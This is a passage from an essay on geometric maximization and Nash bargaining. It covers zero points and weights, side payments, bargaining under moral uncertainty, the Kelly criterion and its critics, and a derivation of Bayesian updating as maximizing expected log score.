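Many goals are best met at an intermediate value, such as a body temperature near 98.6°F. We can imitate this goal by multiplying two scores: the temperature $T$, and $197.2 - T$, which falls as the temperature rises. The product peaks at 98.6. Above 197.2 degrees the second score is negative and the method no longer works, but a person would die well below that temperature.

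The construction has worse problems at ordinary temperatures. The peak is halfway between the two zeros, so choosing the zeros also chooses the ideal temperature. With an upper zero of 200, it would be 100. The product is also so flat that at a life-threatening 108 degrees it is less than 1 percent below its maximum. We could sharpen it by moving the zeros closer together, perhaps to the temperatures at which the body fails, but then we would be using knowledge of physiology to choose the zeros, and natural features were appealing because they required no such choice.

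Zero points and units are easiest to choose when the payoffs are probabilities. In Thompson sampling, the parties are hypotheses, and each one's payoff is the probability that the agent takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This probability can't fall below zero, and it has the same units for every party. But it ignores how much better one action is than another, so an action that is almost the best under a hypothesis adds nothing to that hypothesis's payoff.

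### What a weight measures

Garrabrant thinks that choosing the weights in the veil argument is close to an empirical question about the prior probability that you would find yourself observing the world as a given person. He doesn't think this probability can be the same for everyone, because people "exist to different extents", especially possible future people. This question doesn't arise for weights that represent bargaining power. For a bettor, the weight of a possible future self is the share of the present self that it makes up.

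These readings give the same formula, but the weights change for different reasons. A probability should change in response to evidence. Bargaining power can change because someone bought a weapon or hired a better lawyer. A shareholder's weight changes when shares change hands. An owner of three votes contributes three identical factors to the product, which is the same as one factor cubed.

Because exponents add, it doesn't matter whether we list a party once with a weight of 0.4 or as two identical parties with 0.2 each. A party therefore gains nothing by splitting, provided we fix its total weight first. But if every party on the list gets the same weight, a faction can double its influence by registering as two parties.

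### Side payments

Ignoring scale can also waste a lot of value. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob bargaining over a pile of tokens. Suppose there are 100, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for 10 million dollars each. The Nash solution gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets 500 million dollars. If Bob instead took all the tokens and paid Alice half the proceeds, they would each have 500 million dollars.

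The product alone can't lead us to this deal. If we rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1, the possible splits form the same straight line whether Bob gains a billion times more from a token than Alice or merely reports his utility in smaller units. Letting them pay each other would show how much each would give up for a token. According to the essay, the mistake was leaving these transfers off the list of options, and maximizing the product is fine once they are included. When both value money linearly and have enough of it, the Nash solution is to maximize the total surplus and split it equally.

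A commenter objected to the equal split. If Alice could also get 10 million dollars per token, the fair result would again be 500 million each, so her much worse exchange rate doesn't reduce her share. The author replied that her rate is irrelevant, since no sensible pair would use it, and that the surplus can't exist without her consent. This reply assumes a zero point at which both get nothing. If Bob could walk away with some of the tokens, his zero would be higher, and half the surplus would be a different sum. Transfers determine the size of the surplus, but its division still depends on the zeros.

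They also need something that everyone values roughly linearly. In the comments on Critch's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that this holds in the games that matter most, such as superintelligent systems dividing the resources of the universe. John Wentworth guessed that it might be enough for small changes to have roughly linear effects. Where no money is available, parties could compensate each other by transferring weight. The side-payments essay credits this idea to Critch's work on a learning system that serves several people with different beliefs, in which those whose predictions come true gain influence over later decisions.

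### Moral theories as the parties

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) tests these choices in the case of someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. It models the person's decision as bargaining among the theories, each weighted by the person's credence in it. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result. This is an advantage over the rule of following the most probable theory, under which a theory with 60 percent credence would lose to one with 40 percent if we counted the first as two versions with 30 percent each.

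The zero point is much harder to set. Theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates: the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that picks each theory's favorite option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and something outside the problem, such as doing nothing. They find no candidate uniquely compelling.

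In one of their examples, Abdullah gives out grants, and his credence is divided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications, three of them serious. We can suppose that his credence is divided equally and set each theory's zero point at the worst result according to that theory, either among the three serious applications or among all four.

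| Application | Value, all species | Value, humans only | Product, zero from serious three | Product, zero from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Cruel rat experiments | −50 | 0 | excluded | 0 |

Abdullah should fund disease eradication in the first case and cash transfers in the second, even though the only change is that someone proposed experiments he would never fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend taking the worst result only among options that no other option beats on both theories, which removes the effect of adding the experiments.

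The choice of zero can also outweigh the credences. Suppose you have 99 percent credence in a common-sense theory and 1 percent in a theory on which you should devote your life to helping insects. Each theory assigns 1 to its preferred option and 0 to the other's, and you may randomize. With both zeros at 0, you should help insects with a probability of 1 percent. If we lower the common-sense theory's zero to −49, the probability rises to 50 percent, and at −99 it reaches 100 percent. With its zero at −99, the common-sense theory gets at least 99 of its possible 100 units of gain whatever you do, while the other theory's gain could be 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition under which an unlikely theory's preferred option is chosen with certainty, and say it is unclear whether real cases meet it.

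The result also depends on how many choices we include in one decision. Jenny gives equal credence to two moral theories. Under a utilitarian theory, it matters most whether she funds work against human extinction or a homeless shelter. Under a common-sense theory, it matters most whether she kills one person or lets two die. The theories recommend different options in both choices. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should flip a coin for each, which gives an expected value of 0 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she bargains over both together, she can follow each theory on the choice that matters most under it, which gives a value of 9 under both. It would be best to consider all the decisions of her life together, but that is impossible, and the theory provides no rule for how many to include.

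Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer to put the theories' values on a common scale, using some measure of their spread, and then add them up, weighted by credence. This method also has an arbitrary element, the choice of measure, but it leads to the same decisions whether Jenny considers her two questions together or one at a time, as long as each theory treats them as separate issues.

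## Why bet in proportion to your beliefs, even on a single bet?

When you bet on a coin, you don't know whether you will be the person who sees heads or the one who sees tails. Garrabrant treats these two possible people as parties to a Nash bargain, weighted by their probabilities. They agree on the stake given by the Kelly criterion, which gamblers already knew from an older argument about long series of bets. That argument doesn't cover someone who bets only once, but Garrabrant thinks his does.

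### The Kelly stake

Suppose a bet pays $b$ dollars for each dollar staked. You win with probability $p$ and lose your stake with probability $q = 1 - p$. If you stake a fraction $f$ of your wealth, a win multiplies your wealth by $1 + bf$ and a loss multiplies it by $1 - f$. The logarithm of the geometric expectation is then $p\ln(1+bf) + q\ln(1-f)$, plus a constant for your initial wealth. Its slope in $f$ is zero when $pb(1-f) = q(1+bf)$, and since $p + q = 1$, this gives

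$$f = \frac{bp - q}{b}.$$

The numerator is the average profit per dollar staked, which gamblers call the edge. If it is zero or negative, you should stake nothing. For the earlier 60 percent coin at even money, $f$ is 0.2. Longer odds shrink the stake even when the edge stays the same. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) compares several bets that each return an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. A Kelly bettor stakes 14 percent of wealth on the one that pays even money, but only 2.8 percent on the one that pays five to one.

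### The long-run argument

The formula is named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who wanted to give a practical meaning to Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a channel carries. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets tips about baseball games over an unreliable private wire and can reinvest all winnings. At even money, after $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the gambler's wealth has been multiplied by $(1+f)^W(1-f)^L$. Over a long series, the share of wins approaches $p$, so the logarithm of wealth grows by about $p\ln(1+f) + q\ln(1-f)$ per bet. The Kelly stake maximizes this rate, and in base-2 logarithms the maximum equals Shannon's rate for the wire. If the tips are right 60 percent of the time, wealth typically grows by 2 percent per bet and doubles about every 34 bets.

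Starting from 100 dollars, a gambler who stakes everything each time has an expected wealth of 619 dollars after ten bets, against 148 for the Kelly bettor. But he has a 0.6 percent chance of ending with 102,400 dollars and a 99.4 percent chance of ending with nothing. Kelly showed that in a game that never ends, a gambler who stakes the Kelly fraction will almost surely get ahead of anyone who always stakes some other fraction, and stay ahead.

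The statistician Leo Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) extended this to rivals who change their strategy as they go. If a rival's bets don't become close to Kelly's in the long run, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's grows without limit. Kelly betting also reaches a very large fortune in the shortest expected time. Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing that someone who bets too much on a favorable game will almost surely lose nearly everything. For the 60 percent coin, this happens to anyone who stakes more than about 39 percent of their wealth on each flip.

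Kelly acknowledged limits to his argument. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, he wrote, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and having a fortune. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximize expected money, because his gains add rather than multiply. Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms of wealth add from one bet to the next, so the law of large numbers applies to them. His choice had nothing to do with how much people value money.

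### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorem but denied that it gave him a reason to bet this way. His 1979 paper *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson 2011) begins by conceding that the Kelly bettor will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". But Samuelson would have bet to suit his own taste for risk, and someone else's larger fortune doesn't show that he chose badly.

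Here are the best stakes on the 60 percent coin, at even money, for four utility functions. Each stake is the same whether you have one bet left or a thousand.

| Utility of wealth $w$ | Best stake, as a share of wealth | Belief in heads that would make this the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 100% | 100% |
| $\sqrt{w}$ | 38.5% | 69.2% |
| $\ln w$ | 20% | 60% |
| $-1/w$ | 10.1% | 55.1% |

Suppose two people each start with 100 dollars and bet on 1,000 coin flips, 600 of which come up heads. The Kelly bettor finishes with about 56 billion dollars, and the person with square-root utility finishes with 286 dollars. Yet before the first flip, the square-root bettor's strategy has about 108 times the expected utility of the Kelly strategy, measured by the square-root utility function.

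Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain how this happens in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. Over a long horizon, nearly all of the square-root bettor's expected utility comes from series with about 692 heads, which have a probability of roughly one in a billion. This bettor chooses the Kelly stake for a coin that lands heads 69.2 percent of the time. Someone with utility $-1/w$ instead prepares for an unusually unlucky series. The typical series determines the stake only when utility is logarithmic. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people ought to give such unlikely events so much weight.

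The example could be a reason to doubt that anyone's utility is the square root of wealth. Abram Demski takes this view in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), arguing that nearly every good case for Kelly betting depends on logarithmic utility at some point. Repeating the bet isn't enough to justify Kelly betting, because someone who wants the most expected money should stake everything on each of a thousand bets, just as they should on a single bet.

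Planning for the typical series isn't enough either. Suppose you start with 100 dollars and stake half your money on each flip of a fair coin that pays two dollars per dollar staked. A win doubles your money and a loss halves it, so 50 heads in 100 flips leaves you with 100 dollars. But 51 heads would leave you with 400 dollars and 49 with 25, and the average of those two outcomes is 212.50 dollars. So your wealth may not be close to 100 dollars, even though the share of heads will probably be very close to a half. Demski also rejects defending Kelly betting on the grounds that it maximizes median wealth in the long run, since someone who cares only about the median can ignore a 49 percent chance of disaster. He still considers Kelly a decent rule of thumb, because other evidence suggests that money has roughly logarithmic utility for people.

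Demski makes an exception for people who want to be richer than everyone else, on the grounds that no rival can beat a Kelly bettor more than half the time, but this isn't true of a single bet. Someone who stakes 21 dollars on the coin when you stake 20 will finish ahead of you 60 percent of the time. Finkelstein and Whitley prove a related result that does hold for one bet. In *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, they show that after any number of rounds, the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1. For instance, a rival who doesn't bet has 100/120 of your wealth after heads and 100/80 after tails, so the expected ratio is exactly 1. But Samuelson didn't want to maximize that ratio, and the result matters only to people who do.

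### Possible selves as owners

Garrabrant's argument treats you as two possible people, heads-you and tails-you, and doesn't depend on repeated bets or diminishing returns to money. Heads-you is 1.5 times as likely to exist as tails-you, so a dollar for heads-you counts 1.5 times as much, and you maximize expected money by putting all 100 dollars on heads. Garrabrant describes this as taking tails-you's money for the greater good.

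He proposes that each possible self own a share of the money equal to its probability. Heads-you puts 60 dollars on heads and tails-you puts 40 on tails. Forty dollars on each side cancel out, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads, which is the Kelly stake. Kelly had likewise found that if the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide all his money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever odds are on offer.

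The canceling bets cost money if a win pays only 95 cents per dollar. Heads-you's 60 dollars would become 117 after heads, and tails-you's 40 would become 78 after tails. Both could do better by betting less against each other, but they would have to agree on how to divide the savings. Garrabrant has them bargain, with no money as the zero point for each and with utility linear in money. If you stake $s$ dollars on heads, they maximize

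$$(100 + 0.95s)^{0.6}\,(100 - s)^{0.4}.$$

The product is largest at $s = 17.89$, the value given by the Kelly formula with $b = 0.95$. You end up with 117 dollars after heads or 82.11 after tails. Heads-you gets exactly what he would have had by betting his own share, so all of the savings go to tails-you.

With more than two outcomes, the bargain can include a bet that loses money on average. Suppose three horses have winning chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a dollar on the winner returns 3, 3 or 2.50 dollars, respectively. A dollar on the second horse returns 90 cents on average. Yet Kelly's rule for betting with a bookmaker who takes a cut says that someone with 100 dollars should stake 30 on the first horse and 10 on the second. This leaves 150, 90 or 60 dollars, depending on which horse wins. Betting 25 dollars on the first horse alone would leave 150, 75 or 75. The second bet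 transfers 15 dollars from the self who sees the third horse win to the self who sees the second one win, who has more weight. Kelly pointed out that no "classical gambler" would make such a bet.

### Combining bettors

Garrabrant's favorite property of this rule is that it doesn't matter whether we treat a group of bettors as several agents or one. Suppose you think the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a friend thinks 10 percent. A third person, Marge, has as much money as the two of you together and thinks you and your friend are equally likely to be right.

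| | Wealth | Belief in heads | Net bet at even money | Wealth after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 100 | 60% | 20 on heads | 120 |
| Friend | 100 | 10% | 80 on tails | 20 |
| Marge | 200 | 35% | 60 on tails | 140 |

Together, you and your friend bet 60 dollars on tails, the same as Marge. If everyone had instead bet everything on the side they thought more likely, your bets would have canceled out and Marge would have bet 200 dollars on tails. Garrabrant compares betting everything this way to majority rule, where the result depends on the district boundaries, and Kelly betting to proportional representation.

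After the coin lands heads, Marge's next bet still matches the net of yours and your friend's. You now have six times as much money as your friend. By Bayes' rule, Marge should also consider you six times as likely to be right, because you gave heads a probability of 60 percent and your friend gave it 10. Her new belief in heads is $(6 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.1)/7$, or about 53 percent, so she bets 8 of her 140 dollars on heads. You bet 24 dollars on heads and your friend bets 16 on tails, for a net bet of 8 dollars on heads. The hypotheses in one person's mind can be treated as bettors in the same way, with the person's degree of belief in each hypothesis as its money.

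This depends on a bookmaker who takes no cut. If a winning bet pays 95 cents per dollar staked, you would stake 17.89 dollars on heads and your friend 79.47 on tails, for a net bet of 61.58 on tails, while Marge would bet only 56.32. After heads, you would have 5.7 times your friend's wealth instead of 6. Your net bet would match Marge's only if you and your friend could bet with each other for free and took only your joint bet to the bookmaker.

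### Why should a possible self own anything?

At fair odds, the assumption about ownership is nearly the same as the conclusion. If heads-you owns 60 dollars and bets it on heads, and tails-you owns 40 and bets it on tails, their combined bet is the Kelly stake. With equal shares, you wouldn't bet at all. If you owned everything until the coin landed, you could stake whatever you liked.

The comparison with a group of people is also imperfect. If a utilitarian gives all the cookies to Cookie Monster, there are other people who go without, but only one of your possible selves will ever exist, and that self chose the bet. Garrabrant's answer is that maximizing expected wealth over many bets puts all the money into one very improbable world and leaves you broke in the rest. He writes that this would be fine if the lucky self could send money to the others, but it can't. This answer is strongest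 over many bets, where Kelly's argument was already available, and weaker on a single bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, where the lucky outcome is more likely than not.

The way bettors combine gives more independent support, but for a single round it doesn't single out the Kelly stake. If everyone in the table bets half as much, you and your friend together bet 30 dollars on tails, and so does Marge, so the bets still match. They stop matching on the next flip. After heads, you have 110 dollars and your friend has 60, so your joint bet is 13 dollars on tails, while Marge, who has updated by Bayes' rule, bets about 5 dollars on heads. Only the full Kelly stake moves money between you and your friend at the same rate that Marge's beliefs change. A group that wants its bets not to depend on which members hold the money has good reason to care about this, but it is harder to see why one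 person making a single bet should.

### Why is the zero point no money?

The choice of zero matters as much here as it did for Maya and Leo. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested that the selves' fallback could be to control money in proportion to their probabilities, and another natural fallback is not betting. If a win pays 95 cents, the stakes are as follows:

| What each self gets if they can't agree | Stake on heads |
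|---|---|
| No money | 17.89 |
| The result of betting its own share alone (117 or 78) | 20.36 |
| The original 100 dollars | 0 |

If the fallback is 100 dollars, tails-you vetoes every bet on heads, however favorable. Oddly, the fallback in the middle row gives a stake of 20 dollars at even money, so the selves bet more when the bookmaker starts taking a cut. A fallback of no money therefore seems the best of the three, but mainly because it gives sensible stakes, so we can't then use those stakes as evidence for the bargaining argument.

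The stake also depends on what you count as wealth, as it did for the bettor with a second bank account. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a post from March 2026, describes an even-money game that you win three times out of four. The Kelly stake is half your wealth. If you also count future earnings worth 20 percent of what you own now, the stake rises to 60 percent of your present wealth. If those earnings are worth at least as much as what you own now, the stake is everything you have. The post argues in terms of expected utility, but the calculation is the same as moving each self's zero point below an empty bank account. One commenter replied that people would be less cavalier if they felt they were staking the value of their whole career.

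### Logarithms of logarithms

People who think their utility is already logarithmic in money sometimes ask whether they should maximize the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth. Garrabrant's first answer is that nobody has such a utility function, because utilities are bounded. He adds that on the long-run argument the answer is no, since after enough bets you will almost surely wish you had maximized expected log wealth. (Samuelson would have denied that he'd wish any such thing.)

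The bargaining argument roughly supports betting in proportion to your beliefs, even on a single bet. If each self's utility is the logarithm of one dollar plus its wealth, the bargain approximately maximizes the expected log of log wealth. Garrabrant added the dollar to avoid an infinite penalty at zero wealth. For the 60 percent coin at even money, the stake falls from 20 dollars to about 16.70. Adding a cent instead of a dollar makes the stake about 18.10, so how much you should bet depends on the arbitrary amount added.

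There is also no obvious place to stop adding logarithms. If the log of log wealth now describes how you choose among gambles, letting your selves bargain over it would add a third. To avoid this, we would again need a measure of goodness that doesn't come from choices among gambles. Garrabrant wasn't sure he endorsed the double logarithm. It gives up the neat way bettors combine, and he suspected he might think his preferences were logarithmic only because he had Kelly betting "hard coded" into his intuitions.

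### Half Kelly

Many gamblers find the Kelly stake too large and bet a fixed fraction of it, often half. Ziemba reports a simulation that shows why. Each of 1,000 bettors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, all with a 14 percent edge.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Bettors who finished above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
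| Bettors who finished above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Ziemba cites the 98 percent loss in the worst run when he concedes one of Samuelson's points, that no number of favorable bets guarantees a good result. Half Kelly is also close to the best stake for someone with utility $-1/w$. In the earlier table, half Kelly is 10 percent of wealth and the best stake is 10.1 percent. On the 60 percent coin, half Kelly keeps about three quarters of the full Kelly growth rate.

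Garrabrant instead justifies halving the bet as deference to the market. Suppose you think heads has a 60 percent chance and the market's odds imply 50. If you trust both views equally, your belief becomes 55 percent, and the Kelly bet falls from 20 dollars to 10. You can also picture two bettors with 50 dollars each. One holds your original view and bets 10 dollars, while the other agrees with the market and has no reason to bet.

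The pseudonymous writer SimonM had proposed the same averaging in *Never Go Full Kelly* (2021), with weights that depend on who has more information. SimonM recommends betting full Kelly if you have all the market's information and more, half Kelly if your information is different from the market's but equally important, and one-third Kelly if it is about half as important.

Demski commented that half-Kelly betting is full Kelly betting on a belief you have updated after seeing the market's odds. He is right for a single bet, but Garrabrant finds that over several bets the beliefs change differently. After the coin lands heads once, the half of your money that follows your own view has grown to 60 dollars, while the other half is still 50. By Bayes' rule, your trust in your own view should rise to about 55 percent. A half-Kelly bettor instead returns to equal trust, in effect moving 5 dollars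 from the successful half to the other. Garrabrant sees this as a subsidy for deferring to the market, and considers it reasonable for someone who doesn't fully trust their own way of updating.

SimonM also argues for smaller stakes because we don't know our edge exactly, and betting too much costs more than betting too little. In the coin example, someone who mistakes 60 percent for 70 would stake 40 dollars and slowly lose money over many bets, while someone who mistakes it for 50 wouldn't bet and would lose nothing. Demski didn't see why this would matter to a Bayesian with logarithmic utility, whose probability already includes such doubts. SimonM replied that they were thinking of different cases: a bettor's probabilities can be right on average but wrong about particular bets, and the bets where they are too high do the most damage.

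## Is Bayesian updating a geometric maximization?

The bettors' wealth followed Bayes' rule because successful bets moved money between them. Garrabrant also derives the rule without bets, by treating belief as a fixed amount of probability to divide among possible worlds.

Suppose there are three possible worlds, and you give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To choose new beliefs $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, imagine drawing the true world at random according to your present beliefs, and geometrically maximize the probability that your new beliefs give to it:

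$$q_1^{0.5}\,q_2^{0.3}\,q_3^{0.2}.$$

Shifting a little probability from one world to another raises this product if the second world has the higher ratio of old probability to new. All the ratios are therefore equal at the maximum, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the new beliefs equal the old ones. They should, because you haven't learned anything yet. The calculation is the same as for dividing 100 dollars among people whose zero points are all zero, where each person gets a share equal to their weight.

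An arithmetic maximizer would instead maximize $0.5q_1 + 0.3q_2 + 0.2q_3$, and so become certain of the first world. Suppose we then split the first world into two that differ only in how a coin landed in another city. Each has a probability of 0.25, so the original second world, at 0.3, is now the most likely, and the arithmetic maximizer becomes certain of that one. The geometric maximizer gives 0.25 to each half of the first world and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

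### Adding an observation

Suppose you now observe $X$, which rules out the third world. If we require $P(X) = 1$, then $q_3 = 0$ and the product is zero whatever you believe about the other two worlds, so all the permitted beliefs tie. Garrabrant instead requires only that $P(X)$ be at least some number $b$, finds the beliefs that maximize the product, and then lets $b$ approach 1.

Your old beliefs already give $X$ a probability of 0.8, so they change only if $b$ is above 0.8. In that case, the third world gets $1 - b$, and $b$ is split between the first two in the ratio 5 to 3, by the same argument about ratios. This gives $q_1 = 0.625b$ and $q_2 = 0.375b$.

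| Lowest probability allowed for $X$ | First world | Second world | Third world | Geometric expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.5625 | 0.3375 | 0.1 | 0.342 |
| 0.99 | 0.619 | 0.371 | 0.01 | 0.233 |
| 0.999999 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.000001 | 0.037 |

In the limit, the first two worlds get 0.625 and 0.375. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since it divides each surviving probability by 0.8.

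The rows before the limit are useful too, because evidence often falls short of certainty. The standard rule for such cases is Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If a glimpse in bad light changes your probability that a piece of paper is red from 0.3 to 0.7, the rule scales up the probabilities of all the worlds where it is red by one factor and scales down the rest by another. The table's rows follow the same rule for $X$. At $b = 0.9$, for instance, the first two probabilities are multiplied by 1.125 and the third is halved. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey explained that ordinary conditioning is right only if you become certain of a proposition and its relevance to everything else stays the same. Using a common factor within each group of worlds ensures the second condition.

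### Two directions of divergence

The logarithm of the probability you gave to the true world is called your log score. Maximizing the product therefore maximizes your expected log score. In information theory, the same calculation minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from your old beliefs $p$ to your new beliefs $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Divergence isn't symmetric, and the well-known method of minimum-information updating minimizes $D(q\,\|\,p)$ instead. The two methods agree whenever the evidence fixes the probabilities of a set of mutually exclusive events that cover every possibility. Either divergence then splits into a fixed part, which depends only on those probabilities, and a part that depends on changes within each event, which Jeffrey's rule makes zero. The reversed divergence also gives Bayes' rule without a limit, because a world with $q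 = 0$ adds nothing to the divergence.

The two methods disagree about evidence that fixes a conditional probability. In an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost. Red and Blue territory each contain a Headquarters section and a Second Company section, and she is equally likely to be in any of the four. A radio message tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters section. Minimum-information updating lowers her probability of being in Red territory from 0.5 to 0.467, although the message doesn't seem to be evidence about which territory she is in. The geometric method leaves it at 0.5. Both divergences penalize changing the odds within Red territory, but $D(p\,\|\,q)$ weights this penalty by the old probability of Red and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ weights it by the new one, so lowering the probability of Red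 reduces the penalty only in $D(q\,\|\,p)$.

Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend the answer of 0.5 and show that minimizing the divergence in Garrabrant's direction gives it. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, explains the lower answer as charity toward the informant, in which Judy assumes that the report left out nothing relevant.

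The example also shows that the geometric answer can depend on how we take a quadrant's probability to zero. Suppose the message had been that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters section. This rules out one quadrant, so Bayes' rule gives a third to each of the other three, and Red falls to 1/3. Minimum-information updating approaches the same answer as the odds in the original message grow. But the geometric method keeps Red at 1/2 however long the odds become, so its limit differs from Bayes' rule. It matches Bayes' rule if we instead directly lower the excluded quadrant's probability toward zero, as Garrabrant does with $1 - b$.

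It isn't obvious that 1/3 is always right, either. Douven and Romeijn describe Sarah, who plans to have drinks with Marian at a hotel the next evening. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that they can't have their drinks at the hotel if it does. Sarah shouldn't conclude that rain is less likely, but she would if she ruled out the worlds with both rain and drinks and applied Bayes' rule. Someone has to decide what sort of constraint a message imposes before maximizing anything, and Douven and Romeijn suspect that this may be an art.

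### Learning that two things are independent

Garrabrant thinks the method becomes worthwhile with evidence that Bayes' rule doesn't directly cover. Suppose you think each of two shops has a 50 percent chance of opening tomorrow, and that there is a 90 percent chance that both open or both stay closed. You then learn that they have different owners and suppliers, and that nothing connects them. What should you believe now?

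Among beliefs that make the two events independent, the geometric method picks those with the highest expected log score. For such beliefs, the score is the sum of one term for each shop, so you can maximize the terms separately. Each term is largest when that shop's probability stays at 50 percent, so each of the four combinations of open and closed gets a probability of 25 percent.

The reversed divergence does much worse here. It has two equally good solutions, one where each shop has a 75 percent chance of opening and one where each has a 25 percent chance. This happens because $D(q\,\|\,p)$ heavily penalizes giving probability to worlds that you used to think unlikely, in this case those where only one shop opens. At 75 percent each, such worlds have a total probability of 37.5 percent instead of 50. But nothing you learned gave you a reason to expect both shops to open, or neither.

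Garrabrant suggests other uses for this kind of update, such as making beliefs simpler to store, or reasoning about a choice as if it were independent of its causes. For the shops, though, a Bayesian could start with probabilities for the ways they might be connected, then condition on learning that they aren't. The answer might then differ from 50 percent, because unconnected shops might open more often. The geometric update is a sensible default for someone who has no such probabilities.

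### Merging hypotheses of different detail

A person who is unsure which hypothesis is true usually averages the hypotheses' predictions, as Marge did when she reached 35 percent for heads. We get the same average by choosing the beliefs with the highest geometric expectation, taken first over the hypotheses and then, for each hypothesis, over the worlds weighted by the probabilities that hypothesis gives them. Unlike simple averaging, this also works when some hypotheses leave out details.

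Suppose you trust two hypotheses about the same three worlds equally. The first gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second gives the third world 0.6 and the first two a combined 0.4, without specifying how to divide it. The best merged beliefs are 0.375, 0.225 and 0.4. The third world gets the average of 0.2 and 0.6, and the first two keep their 5 to 3 ratio from the first hypothesis. If we had divided the second hypothesis's 0.4 equally before averaging, the result would have been 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4, which changes the ratio even though neither hypothesis supports the change.

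But the result can be bad when hypotheses conflict. Suppose there are three worlds. One hypothesis gives the first world 0.7, another gives the third world 0.6, and neither distinguishes between the remaining two. With equal trust in each hypothesis, the best merged beliefs are 0.55, 0 and 0.45. The second world gets a probability of zero although neither hypothesis ruled it out, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. Garrabrant thought the method was quite good overall, partly because it can separate how likely you think something is from how strongly you hold that view.

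### Does this explain Bayes' rule?

For ordinary evidence, the derivation is closer to a restatement of Bayes' rule than an explanation of it. Bayes' rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the surviving worlds. Maximizing the product also preserves them, because its exponents are the old probabilities. Someone who doubted that the ratios should be preserved would also doubt that the old probabilities belong in the exponents. Garrabrant conceded that treating Bayes' rule this way was more complicated than just defining it.

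Greaves and Wallace (2006) give a more general argument from accuracy in *Justifying conditionalisation*. They assign a value to having certain beliefs in a certain world, and prove that planning to update by Bayes' rule maximizes the expected value. The result holds for every strictly proper score, meaning one where the expected score of any set of probabilities, calculated using those same probabilities, is higher than that of any alternative. The log score is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared differences between your probabilities and the truth (1 for the true world and 0 for the rest).

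This undermines the contrast between multiplying and adding. The arithmetic maximizer became certain of the first world because they used the probability of the true world as their score, and that score isn't strictly proper. Someone who maximizes the arithmetic expectation of a Brier score keeps the beliefs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the observation. Afterwards, if they count only the worlds that the observation hasn't ruled out, they change their beliefs to 0.625 and 0.375. Bayes' rule is therefore no special reason to multiply.

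Both arguments leave open what you should condition on. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that Greaves and Wallace must assume that the propositions you might learn are true and mutually exclusive. Without that assumption, the best plan is to condition on the fact that you learned $X$, instead of on $X$ itself. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, you pick door 1 of three, and a host who knows where the prize is opens door 3 and shows that it isn't there. If $X$ is "the prize isn't behind door 3", the geometric method gives doors 1 and 2 equal chances. But the host never opens your door or the one with the prize, so he had to open door 3 if the prize is behind door 2, and could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If he chooses at random when he can, door 2 has a probability of 2/3.

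### Why the logarithm?

One answer is that your score should depend only on the probability you gave to the world that turned out to be true. Suppose the score is a smooth function $s$ of that probability. For your own beliefs $p$ to have the highest expected score, shifting a little probability between worlds can't raise that score, so $p_i s'(p_i)$ must be the same for every world. With three or more worlds, this can hold for all beliefs only if $p\,s'(p)$ is constant, which makes $s$ a logarithm, up to scale and an added constant. The result doesn't apply to the Brier score, because that score also depends on how you divided the remaining probability among the false worlds.

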